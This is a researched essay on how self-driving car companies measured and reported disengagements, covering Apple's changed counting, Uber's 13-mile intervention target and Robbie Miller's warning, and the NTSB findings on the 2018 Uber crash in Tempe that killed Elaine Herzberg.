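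Vogt's complaint about incentives was more about routes than drivers. Vogt wrote that, to keep disengagements down, companies chose easy demonstration routes, avoided districts with cyclists and pedestrians, and limited the maneuvers their cars would attempt. These choices lowered $s$, the number of doubtful situations per mile in the earlier formula. The essay's examples of takeovers made out of courtesy or caution matter more for $p$, the driver's readiness to act, because a driver under pressure would drop those takeovers first.

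Instead of counting disengagements, Vogt proposed comparing how human drivers and self-driving cars perform in the same environment and publishing statistically significant results. Safety drivers would have no reason to avoid taking over, because takeovers don't add to the collision count and necessary ones reduce it. But while someone sits in the driver's seat, a low collision rate may reflect that person's skill and not the software's. The comparison tests the software alone only after the company has removed the safety driver, yet the results were supposed to help the company decide whether to do that.

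Cruise was still citing the old measure a year after the essay. In February 2021, according to the Detroit News, its head of government affairs wrote that the company was proud of having averaged 28,520 miles per "reportable disengagement" in 2020, and more than 60,000 in the second half of the year. The promised comparison came after Cruise had driven a million miles with nobody at the wheel. Its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in a comparable environment, and 73% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury, according to IoT World Today's *GM's Cruise Reveals Its Driverless Safety Record*. Comparison with human drivers has since become the accepted standard, but companies still report their data so differently that there is no common yardstick, as Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) points out.

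### Apple's two counts

Apple changed its method partway through its first report, which allows a rough estimate of how much the method affected the disengagement rate. The report, which California released in February 2019, covered April 2017 to November 2018. In the accompanying letter, which AppleInsider quotes at length, Apple explained that it required drivers to take control whenever the car met a scenario beyond its proven abilities, such as roadworks, an approaching emergency vehicle or an unexpected object near the road. Drivers could also take over whenever they thought it necessary. The software returned control to the driver when it detected an error.

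Until June 2018, Apple counted all of these events. From July, it counted only what it called Important Disengagements, those that might have led to a safety-related event or a breach of the rules of the road.

| Apple's count | Autonomous miles | Events counted | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events, April 2017 to June 2018 | 24,604 | 76,557 | 0.32 |
| Important events only, July to November 2018 | 56,135 | 28 | 2,005 |
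| Both periods added together | 80,739 | 76,585 | 1.05 |

Apple's cars drove about 6,200 times as many miles per disengagement under the narrow count as under the broad one. The two counts cover different months, so better software or easier roads could explain some of the change, but not a 6,200-fold improvement over a summer. At the earlier rate, Apple's drivers and software would have ended autonomous mode about 175,000 times in the later period, for which Apple counted 28 disengagements. Two of those 28 were collisions in which other motorists struck Apple's cars.

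Press reports at the time mostly used the mixed average of one disengagement every 1.1 miles, and Robohub called Apple's number "absolutely ridiculous". That average does not describe any period of Apple's testing, because it divides the disengagements from roughly the first fourteen months by the miles from all twenty. MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) suggested that Apple would rank much higher if its competitors used a similar threshold.

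Apple's drivers had taken manual control 40,198 times in the first period, about once every 0.6 miles, because the company had told them to be cautious. This made Apple look like the worst developer in California. Apple then changed what it counted, and nothing in the letter suggests that it asked its drivers to wait longer before taking over. Changing the count was better for other road users than asking drivers to wait, but it made the figure useless for tracking Apple's progress.

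Apple told the DMV that it expected to keep reporting important disengagements, yet it reported one every 118 miles in 2019 and one every 145 miles in 2020, according to Fortune (2021). Either the cars had become 17 times worse between late 2018 and 2019, or Apple had moved the threshold again, or it had begun testing on much harder roads. The published rates alone don't show which of these happened. Fortune took the change from 118 to 145 miles as a sign that the technology had improved.

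### What filtering does for the driver

Apple's case suggests that sorting takeovers afterwards can protect a cautious driver. Brad Templeton's *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* describes the ideal arrangement, in which companies tell drivers to disengage whenever they have a concern, and the more sophisticated teams rebuild the scene in a simulator to find out whether the concern was justified.

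The three invented drivers from earlier each covered 10,000 miles. Suppose a perfect simulator identifies which of their takeovers prevented a crash, and the company reports only those.

| Driver | Miles per takeover, unfiltered | Crashes prevented, on average | Miles per reported takeover | Actual crashes, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, always takes over | 100 | 1.08 | about 9,300 | 0 |
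| B, holds back | 556 | 0.90 | about 11,100 | 0.18 |
| C, seldom looks | 556 | 0.19 | about 51,400 | 0.89 |

With the filter, B's lead over A shrinks from more than fivefold to 20%, so a company gains little by discouraging needless takeovers. But C, the most dangerous of the three, now has by far the best figure. A filter applies only to takeovers that happened, so it corrects for drivers who step in too often but not for drivers who fail to step in when they should.

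Adding the actual crashes to the simulated ones solves this problem. The total is then 1.08 for all three drivers, because a crash that a driver fails to prevent counts as actual instead of simulated. Schwall and colleagues published both kinds together, listing 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones for Phoenix. Two of the 29 were real collisions that followed a takeover and would have been somewhat worse without it. California collected the actual and simulated crashes in separate reports.

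All of this assumes a perfect simulator, but nobody can check a simulator's prediction of what would have happened without the takeover. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* by working entirely inside a driving simulator, where they could run the same scene twice with different actions. They tested two AI models that generate video of how a drive might continue. In one scene, a red car comes out of a side street. When a model had to predict what the camera would have recorded if the test car had accelerated, it produced a plausible video without the red car, because it had received only the footage from before the red car appeared.

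Waymo's 2020 method avoids this mistake because it keeps the recorded movements of other road users after the takeover. Schwall and colleagues still call the results "informative, but not definitive". Some simulated crashes would not have happened because the other person would have reacted differently, and some harmless-looking events would have ended in a crash if the other person had been distracted. Waymo also applies its model of human reactions only where the first replay shows an overlap, so the model can rule out a suspected crash but can't find one that the replay missed.

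Someone also has to choose the simulation's settings. Waymo's model gives a single response to each situation, and Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that differences in reaction time can decide whether a simulated contact occurs. An engineer who assumes that the driver behind reacts slightly faster can turn a reportable takeover into a harmless one without doing anything plainly dishonest. The looser standards at Cruise and Apple, "immediate safety" and "might have resulted", leave even more room for judgment. If the people applying them know that the result will appear in a public ranking, they face the pressure that the safety driver once faced.

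Templeton worried that companies would "fudge, or worse, take risks" to improve a score. Taking risks is worse because a driver who waits too long to take over endangers people immediately. Classifying takeovers too generously can still lead to harm later. Google used the same judgments of safety significance to decide which events needed prompt attention from its engineers, so wrongly marking a takeover harmless could leave a fault in the software. A regulator might also let a company remove its safety drivers because of a flattering disengagement rate.

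The pressure to avoid disengagements can also affect how the software is set up. Templeton noted that self-driving software constantly produces warnings, most of them minor, and that each team decides which are serious enough to make the car hand over control. Raising that threshold improves the published figure because the car keeps driving through faults that would previously have ended autonomous mode. Google's rise from 785 to 5,318 miles per disengagement depended on such a threshold. Google described its threshold as conservative, but outsiders had no way to confirm this.

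Cruise later gave regulators a reason not to rely on a company's account of an event. In October 2023, one of its driverless cars ran over a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged the victim 20 feet while pulling over. In early communications with some regulators, Cruise disclosed that the car had stopped after the impact but not that it had dragged anyone, according to Fortune (2024). The stakes were far higher in reporting this crash than in sorting takeovers, but outsiders can check a company's account of a crash against witnesses and injuries. A takeover that a company has marked harmless usually leaves only the company's own logs. Templeton concluded that without audits it would be hard to make sure everyone measured the same way. When the first report came out, Consumer Watchdog had asked Google to release any video of its disengagements.

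## Uber's target for miles between interventions in Arizona

In March 2018, Uber was struggling to meet its target of an average of 13 miles between takeovers for its self-driving cars in Arizona. Google, Cruise and Apple had chosen which takeovers to include in reports that California required, but Arizona required no report from Uber. Uber set the target itself, so any pressure the target put on safety drivers, whom Uber called vehicle operators, came from inside the company and from competition with other developers.

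### A state that asked for no reports

In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company had refused to get a testing permit, according to Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022). Within hours Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, tweeted, "California may not want you; but AZ does!" The next day Uber loaded its Volvos onto trucks bound for Arizona.

Ducey had signed an executive order in 2015 that told state agencies to support the testing of self-driving cars on public roads. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* on the Tempe crash summarizes the order. The order's rules, written for university pilot programs, required a licensed operator, monitoring of the vehicle and proof of financial responsibility. They did not mention takeovers, and federal guidance was voluntary.

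Uber returned some cars to San Francisco in March 2017, but a year later it had not tested there long enough to have to file a report with California. That report would have covered only California miles, and Arizona had become Uber's largest test site. By the time of the crash, the Tempe operation had 40 cars and 254 vehicle operators and did most of its testing on an 11.2-mile route.

Competition alone gave Uber a reason to care about takeovers. Travis Kalanick, its chief executive until 2017, believed that the company had to at least tie for first place in self-driving or "Uber is no longer a thing". Daisuke Wakabayashi, who first reported the 13-mile target in the New York Times, told Cheddar that Uber was years behind Waymo and "racing to catch up". California's rule also affected Uber indirectly, because it gave journalists Waymo's and Cruise's figures to compare with anything that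 leaked from Uber.

### From one mile to 13

The first leaks came in March 2017, when Anand's *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* described an internal performance report on the Arizona cars that BuzzFeed News had obtained. Uber was tracking three kinds of event. An "intervention" was any return of control to the human, and Uber told BuzzFeed News that this could include the car handing back control towards the end of a trip. In a "critical" intervention, the system gave up control or the driver prevented a likely collision. A "bad experience" was hard braking, a jerk or anything else that might startle a passenger.

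| Week of March 5, 2017 | Scottsdale Road | Arizona State University loop |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per intervention | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| Miles per "bad experience" | 2 | 7 |
| "Critical" interventions | not given | none in 449 miles |

Of the three counts, the critical one is closest to what Waymo reported to California. Uber's cars had no critical interventions in 449 miles, but a car that needed one every 200 miles on average would still get that far without one about 11% of the time. Bryant Walker Smith told BuzzFeed News that the figures suggested drivers were regularly stepping in out of caution, even when no accident was imminent. Uber's drivers don't seem to have been reluctant to take over, at least that week.

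The New York Times published its account on March 23, 2018, five days after the crash. According to Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash*, the Times had 100 pages of company documents and had spoken to people familiar with Uber's operations. As of March, the cars could not meet Uber's target of 13 miles per intervention. Waymo had reported nearly 5,600 miles per intervention in California, and Cruise more than 1,200.

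It is less certain how far short of the target Uber's cars fell. Cheddar's summary reported the target as a result, saying the cars could go 13 miles before they needed a human. But Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving-truck division, wrote in an internal email that month that drivers had to take over every one to three miles, according to Smart Cities Dive. If Miller's figure and the target are based on the same events, the cars had to go between 4 and 13 times as far between takeovers to meet the target.

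A target of this kind could put more pressure on drivers than California's reports did. In those reports, Google and Apple could improve their figures by reporting a smaller share of their drivers' takeovers. If Uber was still counting every intervention, as it had in 2017, it could reach 13 miles between interventions only with better software, easier roads or drivers who took over less often. A takeover made out of caution would then have lowered the figure as much as one that prevented a collision.

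### The comparison with Waymo

Waymo's figure was about 430 times Uber's target, but the two aren't directly comparable because Waymo left out takeovers that it judged irrelevant to safety. In 2019, Waymo's drivers in Phoenix ended autonomous mode at least 58 times as often per mile as the company reported disengagements in California. If the same ratio held in 2017, Waymo's cars went at most 96 miles between disengagements of any kind, or about seven times Uber's target.

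That estimate is rough, because it combines two places and applies a later year's ratio to 2017. It also favors Uber, since it compares Uber's goal of 13 miles with Waymo's actual result. Compared with the one to three miles in Miller's email, 96 miles would put Waymo about 30 to 100 times ahead. Waymo probably did have a large lead, but differences in how the companies counted could account for much of the 430-fold gap.

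The distance between interventions also depended on the roads. Fortune (2017) pointed out that Uber had logged many of its miles in Pittsburgh, where driving is arguably harder than on a California highway. In Arizona, the BuzzFeed News figures show that Uber's cars went almost twice as far between interventions on the university loop as on Scottsdale Road in the same week.

Uber's drivers also worked under different instructions. According to Jalopnik's summary of the Times report, Uber had two groups in the Phoenix area. One put cars through "stress" situations that would have ended in a crash without the driver's intervention. The other carried passengers, and Uber encouraged those drivers to take over even to prevent a sharp turn or hard braking. Uber later merged the groups, and passenger rides ended in November 2017, according to the NTSB report. After that, drivers had less reason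 to take over for comfort, so miles per intervention could have risen without any change in the software.

After the crash, an Uber spokesperson told CityLab (2018) that miles per intervention did not show how safe the company's testing was overall. Critics made the same objection to California's reports, but Uber had still set its engineers a goal based on that measure.

### The chief executive's ride and the limit on "bad experiences"

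Dara Khosrowshahi replaced Kalanick in 2017 and considered shutting the self-driving project down. He was due to visit the Phoenix operation in April 2018, and the team planned a ride through difficult, unpredictable road conditions without any takeovers.

Even cars that met the 13-mile target could easily have needed a takeover during the planned ride. Suppose the ride was one lap of the 11.2-mile Tempe route, and takeovers occurred independently at a constant rate. At 13 miles per takeover, the chance of a lap without one is about 42%. At three miles per takeover, the better end of Miller's range, it is about 2%. For a 90% chance, the cars would have had to average about 106 miles per takeover, and difficult conditions would have made a clean ride less likely. A carefully chosen route would have improved the odds, as would a driver who gave the car more time to correct itself. None of the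 accounts of the planned ride describes what Uber intended to tell the driver.

Uber had already used runs without takeovers as evidence that a vehicle was ready. In October 2016 Otto, a self-driving-truck company that Uber had bought, delivered a load of beer along 120 miles of Colorado highway with the driver out of the seat. Before that, according to Anand, the truck completed five test runs in a row, 625 miles in total, without needing a takeover. Steven Shladover, who chaired a federal research committee on vehicle automation, told BuzzFeed News that this testing provided no evidence about whether the system was safe.

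Khosrowshahi never took the ride. Morris (2018), in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*, reported that the chief executive had canceled the visit and that Uber denied the cancellation was connected with the crash. Business Insider later reported that the crash was the reason.

Business Insider's investigation, published in November 2018, drew on seven current and former employees of the unit and on internal emails, meeting notes and other documents. One was a "product requirement document" that a member of the product team sent out in November 2017, asking engineers to think of "rider-experience metrics" and allowing one "bad experience" per ride at a large demonstration planned for the end of the year. The demonstration was separate from Khosrowshahi's April ride, although employees described both as attempts to prove the unit was making progress.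 One software developer called the limit "an awfully high bar to meet". At the leaked report's rates for March 2017, 11.2 miles would have included between 1.6 and 5.6 bad experiences.

The limit on bad experiences would not by itself have discouraged takeovers. A driver can often prevent a jolt by taking over early, as Uber had encouraged its passenger-carrying drivers to do, but each early takeover lowers miles per intervention. To improve both figures at once, Uber had to change the software. Employees told Business Insider that engineers could easily tune a car to drive more smoothly, but that with immature software this meant making the car ignore some of what it detected. The safety driver had to handle any real hazard the car ignored.

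Employees and documents also linked the planned ride to the decision to suppress hard emergency braking, according to Business Insider, though the engineers who announced that change by email cited safety. Managers had personal reasons to impress Khosrowshahi, since directors earned around $1 million a year and would lose their jobs if the project closed. Several employees described bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, whether or not the testing had been careful.

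Uber replied that only a few people had received milestone bonuses and that it had recently ended them. It also told Business Insider that it had reviewed its safety procedures and made many changes. At a staff meeting after the investigation appeared, Khosrowshahi admitted several times that "we have screwed up", according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*.

### Robbie Miller's warning

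On March 13, 2018, five days before the crash, Miller sent the email with the one-to-three-mile figure to Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit; Jon Thomason, its vice president of software; and five other executives and lawyers. The Information revealed the email that December. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of poor behavior by the safety driver or the software. He said a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February and the fleet was hitting things every 15,000 miles.

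Those two figures are reasonably consistent. Fourteen damaged cars at one per 15,000 miles would mean 210,000 miles in the month, or about 52,000 a week, and Wired reports that Uber was boasting of 84,000 miles a week in late 2017.

According to MyJoyOnline, Miller's email also described a car that had driven along the sidewalk for several meters and a test car that avoided a collision only because a vehicle in the next lane swerved out of its way. He complained that senior managers left the logs of such incidents unread for days or weeks. He wanted Uber to cut its fleet by up to 85%, stop testing after every accident and review even minor incidents immediately. According to Wired, he also wanted a second operator back in each car, since Uber had cut the crew to one the previous autumn.

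In the passages that these outlets published, Miller complained that Uber had not properly vetted or trained some drivers and rarely dismissed those who repeatedly broke the rules, but he did not accuse managers of discouraging takeovers. Still, his examples show a weakness in the 13-mile target. A driver who lets a car wander onto the sidewalk before correcting it adds one intervention to the count, the same as a driver who corrects it early.

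Miller had reasons to dislike Uber by the time the email came out, since he was working for a start-up led by Anthony Levandowski, whom Uber had fired as head of its self-driving unit. But he wrote the email before the crash, when he could not have known how damning it would look. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that The Information also checked his claims with current and former employees. In its reply to Corbett, Uber did not dispute the email's contents. It said that the team was focused on "safely and responsibly returning to the road" and that an internal safety review had included the information in the email.

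Miller later accused companies, in a 2019 study, of using "absurd definitions" to inflate their miles per disengagement, according to The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019). His criticism is about how companies count takeovers and does not suggest that drivers were making too few.

### Whether anyone told drivers not to take over

None of these accounts reports that anyone at Uber told drivers not to take over. The evidence is stronger for some parts of the story than for others.

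| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Uber had a 13-mile target, which its cars missed | Company documents, reported by the New York Times |
| Uber planned to allow one "bad experience" per demonstration ride | Company document seen by Business Insider |
| Drivers were taking over every one to three miles in March 2018 | Miller's email |
| Managers feared that Khosrowshahi would close the unit | Mostly unnamed employees |
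| Milestone bonuses encouraged bad behavior | Unnamed employees; Uber says few people received them |
| Drivers held back because of the target | Inference |

However, Uber's written instructions encouraged drivers to take over. According to the NTSB report, Uber trained drivers to keep their hands and feet hovering over the controls and to take over for any unsafe maneuver, or if the car ran a red light or strayed from its lane or route. Uber based drivers' bonuses on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, with no mention of takeovers. The examples in its disciplinary policy include hitting a curb, running a red light and using a phone, but not taking over unnecessarily.

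Uber's target could have discouraged drivers from taking over even without an order, since Starsky's driver held back without one. But Starsky had put its figure on a large board and told staff that investors cared about it. No account describes Uber's managers showing drivers the target of 13 miles between interventions or comparing drivers by it, so it may have put far more pressure on engineers and executives than on drivers.

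Uber came closest to an admission in its safety report of November 2018. According to Business Insider, Uber acknowledged there that some of its ways of measuring progress before the crash had created "perverse incentives". Business Insider explains that too much focus on miles without human help may make employees feel pressured not to take control "even when they should". That explanation appears to be the outlet's own, and the article gives no example of a driver who felt this way.

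There is better evidence that Uber pressed operators to cover distance. Employees told Wired that leaders demanded that operators "crush miles" throughout 2017, and Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, called the goals "pretty purposely outrageous". Ryan Kelley, a former safety driver in Pittsburgh, told CityLab that operators never had individual mileage goals, but that some managers pressed him to drive more miles and skip breaks. Uber replied that drivers could rest for 10 to 15 minutes whenever they needed, without consequences. Kelley had lost his job over a stop-sign violation that he disputed, and was bitter about it.

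A mileage goal affects drivers differently from a takeover target. A takeover interrupts autonomous mode for only a few moments, so a driver who wants more miles gains little by delaying it but much more by skipping a break. A mileage goal is therefore more likely to lead tired drivers to miss hazards than to make alert drivers delay taking over. A former Tempe driver, whom Uber had dismissed for using a phone, told CityLab that drivers could go an hour or two without having to take over and that it was tempting to look away.

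After the crash, an internal review recommended that Uber revise how it monitored its drivers and the metrics it used to judge their performance, to encourage attentiveness and safety. Uber had already asked the research organization RAND in 2017 for help with a framework for measuring the cars' safety, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for "Tractable, Credible" Safety Metrics* (2018). RAND's report suggested tracking both collisions and early signs of trouble, such as traffic violations. Uber cited that work in its November 2018 safety report but did not fully develop its own framework.

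## The fatal crash in Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday, March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a modified Volvo XC90 in autonomous mode, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had spent most of the previous six seconds looking down. Uber was struggling at the time to reach its target of 13 miles between interventions, so the crash is an obvious case to examine for pressure on drivers not to take over. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of its 20-month investigation.

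### The last six seconds

Vasquez was on her second lap of the 11.2-mile test loop, in the right lane of a dry road with street lighting. Herzberg was crossing from the left, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The median beside her had decorative X-shaped brick paths that looked like a place to walk, although signs told pedestrians not to cross there. The following sequence comes from the car's data and cabin camera video.

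| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead and labels her a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down since about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar, a laser sensor, labels her "other", standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | New label: vehicle, standing still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Still a vehicle, now expected to drive along the next lane | Looking down |
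| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Label switches several times between vehicle and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | New label: bicycle, standing still | Looking down |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Still a bicycle, now expected to ride along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | "Other", standing still, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; steering around her no longer possible; braking suppressed for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
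| 0.2 | 40.5 | Suppression ends; alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Autonomous mode ends | Turns the wheel to the left |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the impact, but only because it was due to turn right at the next intersection.

The changing labels mattered because Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and the usual behavior of its class, and discarded the past positions whenever the class changed. The classes were vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle, and "other" for anything the software didn't recognize. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and that an "other" object would stay where it was. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, yet from 5.2 seconds before impact the software predicted either that she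 would stand still or that she would move north in the lane next to the car's. It didn't predict that she would be fully in the car's path until the last label, 1.2 seconds before impact.

The software never labeled her a pedestrian. The correct label would have helped only partly, because Uber had not programmed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict that someone would do so only if it had continuously recognized them as a pedestrian and measured their speed. Uber's operators, though, were prepared for jaywalkers. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing midblock. Uber had also trained them on a closed course with motorized dummies that stepped into the road.

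### Why the car did not brake

Uber had limited how hard its software could brake. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 meters per second squared (0.71 g), or a deceleration that built up faster than 5 meters per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, giving the operator a chance to take over. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked up to the limits. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

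Uber's reason was that unfinished software often detects hazards that aren't there, and it told investigators that it wanted to prevent unnecessary extreme maneuvers. The concern was reasonable, because sudden braking for no visible reason could cause rear-end collisions. In 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber recorded for cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car, although the NTSB did not investigate why each collision happened.

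The suppression left the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency, but Uber gave the operator no signal when an emergency began. Vasquez heard the alarm only 0.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB wrote in its preliminary findings that "the system is not designed to alert the operator" (Fortune, 2018).

The one-second delay was probably not decisive by itself; the late recognition of the emergency and Uber's limits on braking mattered more. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the software recognized the emergency. If the car had started braking at once within Uber's limits, it would still have been building up deceleration when it reached her, and would have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. Full braking, which the Tempe police measured at 0.92 g on that road, would have stopped the car in about 68 feet. Real brakes take a moment to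 reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

Uber's setup switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever the car was in autonomous mode. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that Volvo's system was incompatible with Uber's because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, in 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

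In those simulations, Volvo's system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, only 0.2 seconds before the point when Uber's software had recognized the emergency. But Volvo's system braked hard, which slowed the car enough for Herzberg to walk clear. It would also have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact, about a second and a half before Vasquez looked up.

Volvo had an interest in the result of its simulation, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system would also have been near the top of its speed range, since it could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 mph. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed greatly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that Uber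 had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

### What an attentive driver could have done

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The car was coming out of a curve, where drivers don't usually scan beyond their own lane, so even a careful driver might have missed her when the radar first detected her. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg 243 feet ahead and entering the next lane. At 44 mph, a full stop takes about 2.1 seconds at 0.92 g. The NTSB therefore estimated that the driver had 1.9 seconds from the start of the straight, or 3.5 seconds from the first radar detection, to start braking.

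This estimate is cautious, because a braking car covers less ground than one that keeps its speed for the same time. At 0.92 g, the Volvo could have stopped from 44 mph in about 70 feet. Without braking, it would have covered that distance in just over a second. An attentive driver may therefore have had almost a second longer than the NTSB allowed.

Darkness does not seem to have been a serious obstacle. Herzberg appears in the dashboard video only about two seconds before the impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that people could see considerably farther than the video suggests. In a police test four days after the crash, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague in dark clothing with a bicycle from 637 feet away. That is an upper limit for an ordinary driver, because the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, but it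 is more than two and a half times the distance at the start of the straight.

Vasquez repeatedly looked away from the road throughout the trip. She spent nearly 11 of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, or 34% of the time, looking down towards the bottom of the center console. On the first lap, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel a third of a mile. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds.

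### How supervision had weakened

When Vasquez joined Uber in June 2017, two people rode in each test car. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, and the other noted unusual events on a laptop in the passenger seat. In September and October 2017, Uber switched to one operator per car, who also recorded events on a dashboard tablet with only one or two taps each. Uber told the NTSB that the change let it run more cars. Vasquez began working alone on October 25, less than five months before the crash. General Motors' Cruise still used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

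The tablet made the notes simpler, but one person now had to take them and watch the road. Uber had encouraged operators to report one another for breaking safety rules, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, and the change removed the only colleague who could see what the operator was doing. Robbie Miller, the manager who wrote to Uber's executives five days before the crash, had asked for the second operator to return.

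A camera in each car recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the video. Uber said that managers made random checks, then conceded that these were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. It could not document how often they happened. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber found 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, though its disciplinary rules called for dismissal in such cases. Because Uber mostly checked operators after a complaint, the real number was probably higher.

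Vasquez had driven 152 hours in autonomous mode and completed the loop 73 times. Nobody had complained about her, and her file contained no disciplinary action. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had watched video of her before the crash.

Uber had written rules, including a ban on phones, and a poster near the drivers' lounge in Tempe with the message that phones could wait. But it had little organization to enforce the rules. The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving unit had a team working on the technical safety of the system, but no operational safety division and no manager dedicated to preventing accidents. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, handled accident prevention alongside other duties. The unit also had no formal safety plan.

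### The findings and the objection to them

In November 2019, the NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and lacking adequate measures against automation complacency, and traced all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's Department of Transportation had not overseen testing sufficiently.

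The NTSB regarded Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and said that humans are very poor at watching an automated system for failures. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, asked in a concurring statement why anyone would glance at a phone 23 times in three minutes, and answered that Vasquez had made the same trip 73 times without trouble.

In *Death By Uber 4*, the human-factors consultant Marc Green accepts almost all of this analysis but objects to the conclusion. He argues that if putting one person in front of a reliable system for 73 laps predictably makes them inattentive, then the people who created those conditions caused the crash at least as much as the person in the seat. Uber had plenty of time and money to prevent it, while Vasquez had a few seconds. Green also says Herzberg had a better chance than Vasquez to avoid the collision, because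 she could have waited for the car to pass.

Green suspects that the NTSB used "probable cause" in a traditional sense, meaning the event closest in time to the accident, with earlier events as contributing factors. Under that custom, the operator will nearly always be named as the probable cause, since a safety driver's job is to be the last person able to prevent a crash. The NTSB says it does not assign fault or blame, but most readers will take a "cause" to be more blameworthy than a "contributing factor".

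The NTSB did blame Uber's lack of oversight for conditions that led to Vasquez's distraction, so the order of the findings matters less than their content. Green's case is also weaker for this trip than for safety drivers in general. Complacency readily explains a wandering mind or an overlong glance, but streaming a show for the whole trip involves more of a decision, and the NTSB called the 26.5-second glance deliberate. Green would reply that 72 uneventful laps had shaped that decision too. That is plausible, and it would help explain why Uber had already caught 18 other operators with phones, but most operators presumably drove the same loop without watching a show.

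The NTSB also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, to require and evaluate a safety report from every company testing on public roads. It asked Arizona to make companies apply for permission and explain how they would deal with inattentive operators. Arizona had not changed its requirements for cars with an operator inside by the time of the final report. Robert Sumwalt (2019), then chairman of the NTSB, said in his Senate testimony, *Highly Automated Vehicles*, that the board remained concerned about the safety culture of the many companies besides Uber running similar tests.

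### The case against Rafaela Vasquez

Investigators could not tell from the video alone what Vasquez had been looking at, because the bottom of the console was out of the camera's view. She told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat and she had been using the tablet just before the crash. But the tablet's records showed that she had not touched it in the 19 minutes before the crash. The cabin video also showed her taking a phone out of a backpack before the drive and putting it at the bottom of the console.

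Records from a streaming service showed that Vasquez's account had played a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip. The show was NBC's *The Voice*, according to ISHN, a trade publication on workplace safety. According to Green, Vasquez later said that she had been communicating with Uber's base through Slack, a workplace messaging app, as part of her job. This is consistent with the streaming records, which show that the program was playing but not where she was looking.

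Green regards the choice between the show and the messages as the wrong question, because either way something had made the operator comfortable looking away. That is largely right about the cause of the crash, but the difference matters considerably for Uber's responsibility. Watching the show would have broken a rule that Uber failed to enforce, whereas reading work messages at 44 mph may have been what Uber expected of her, and Uber had removed the second person who could have read them instead.

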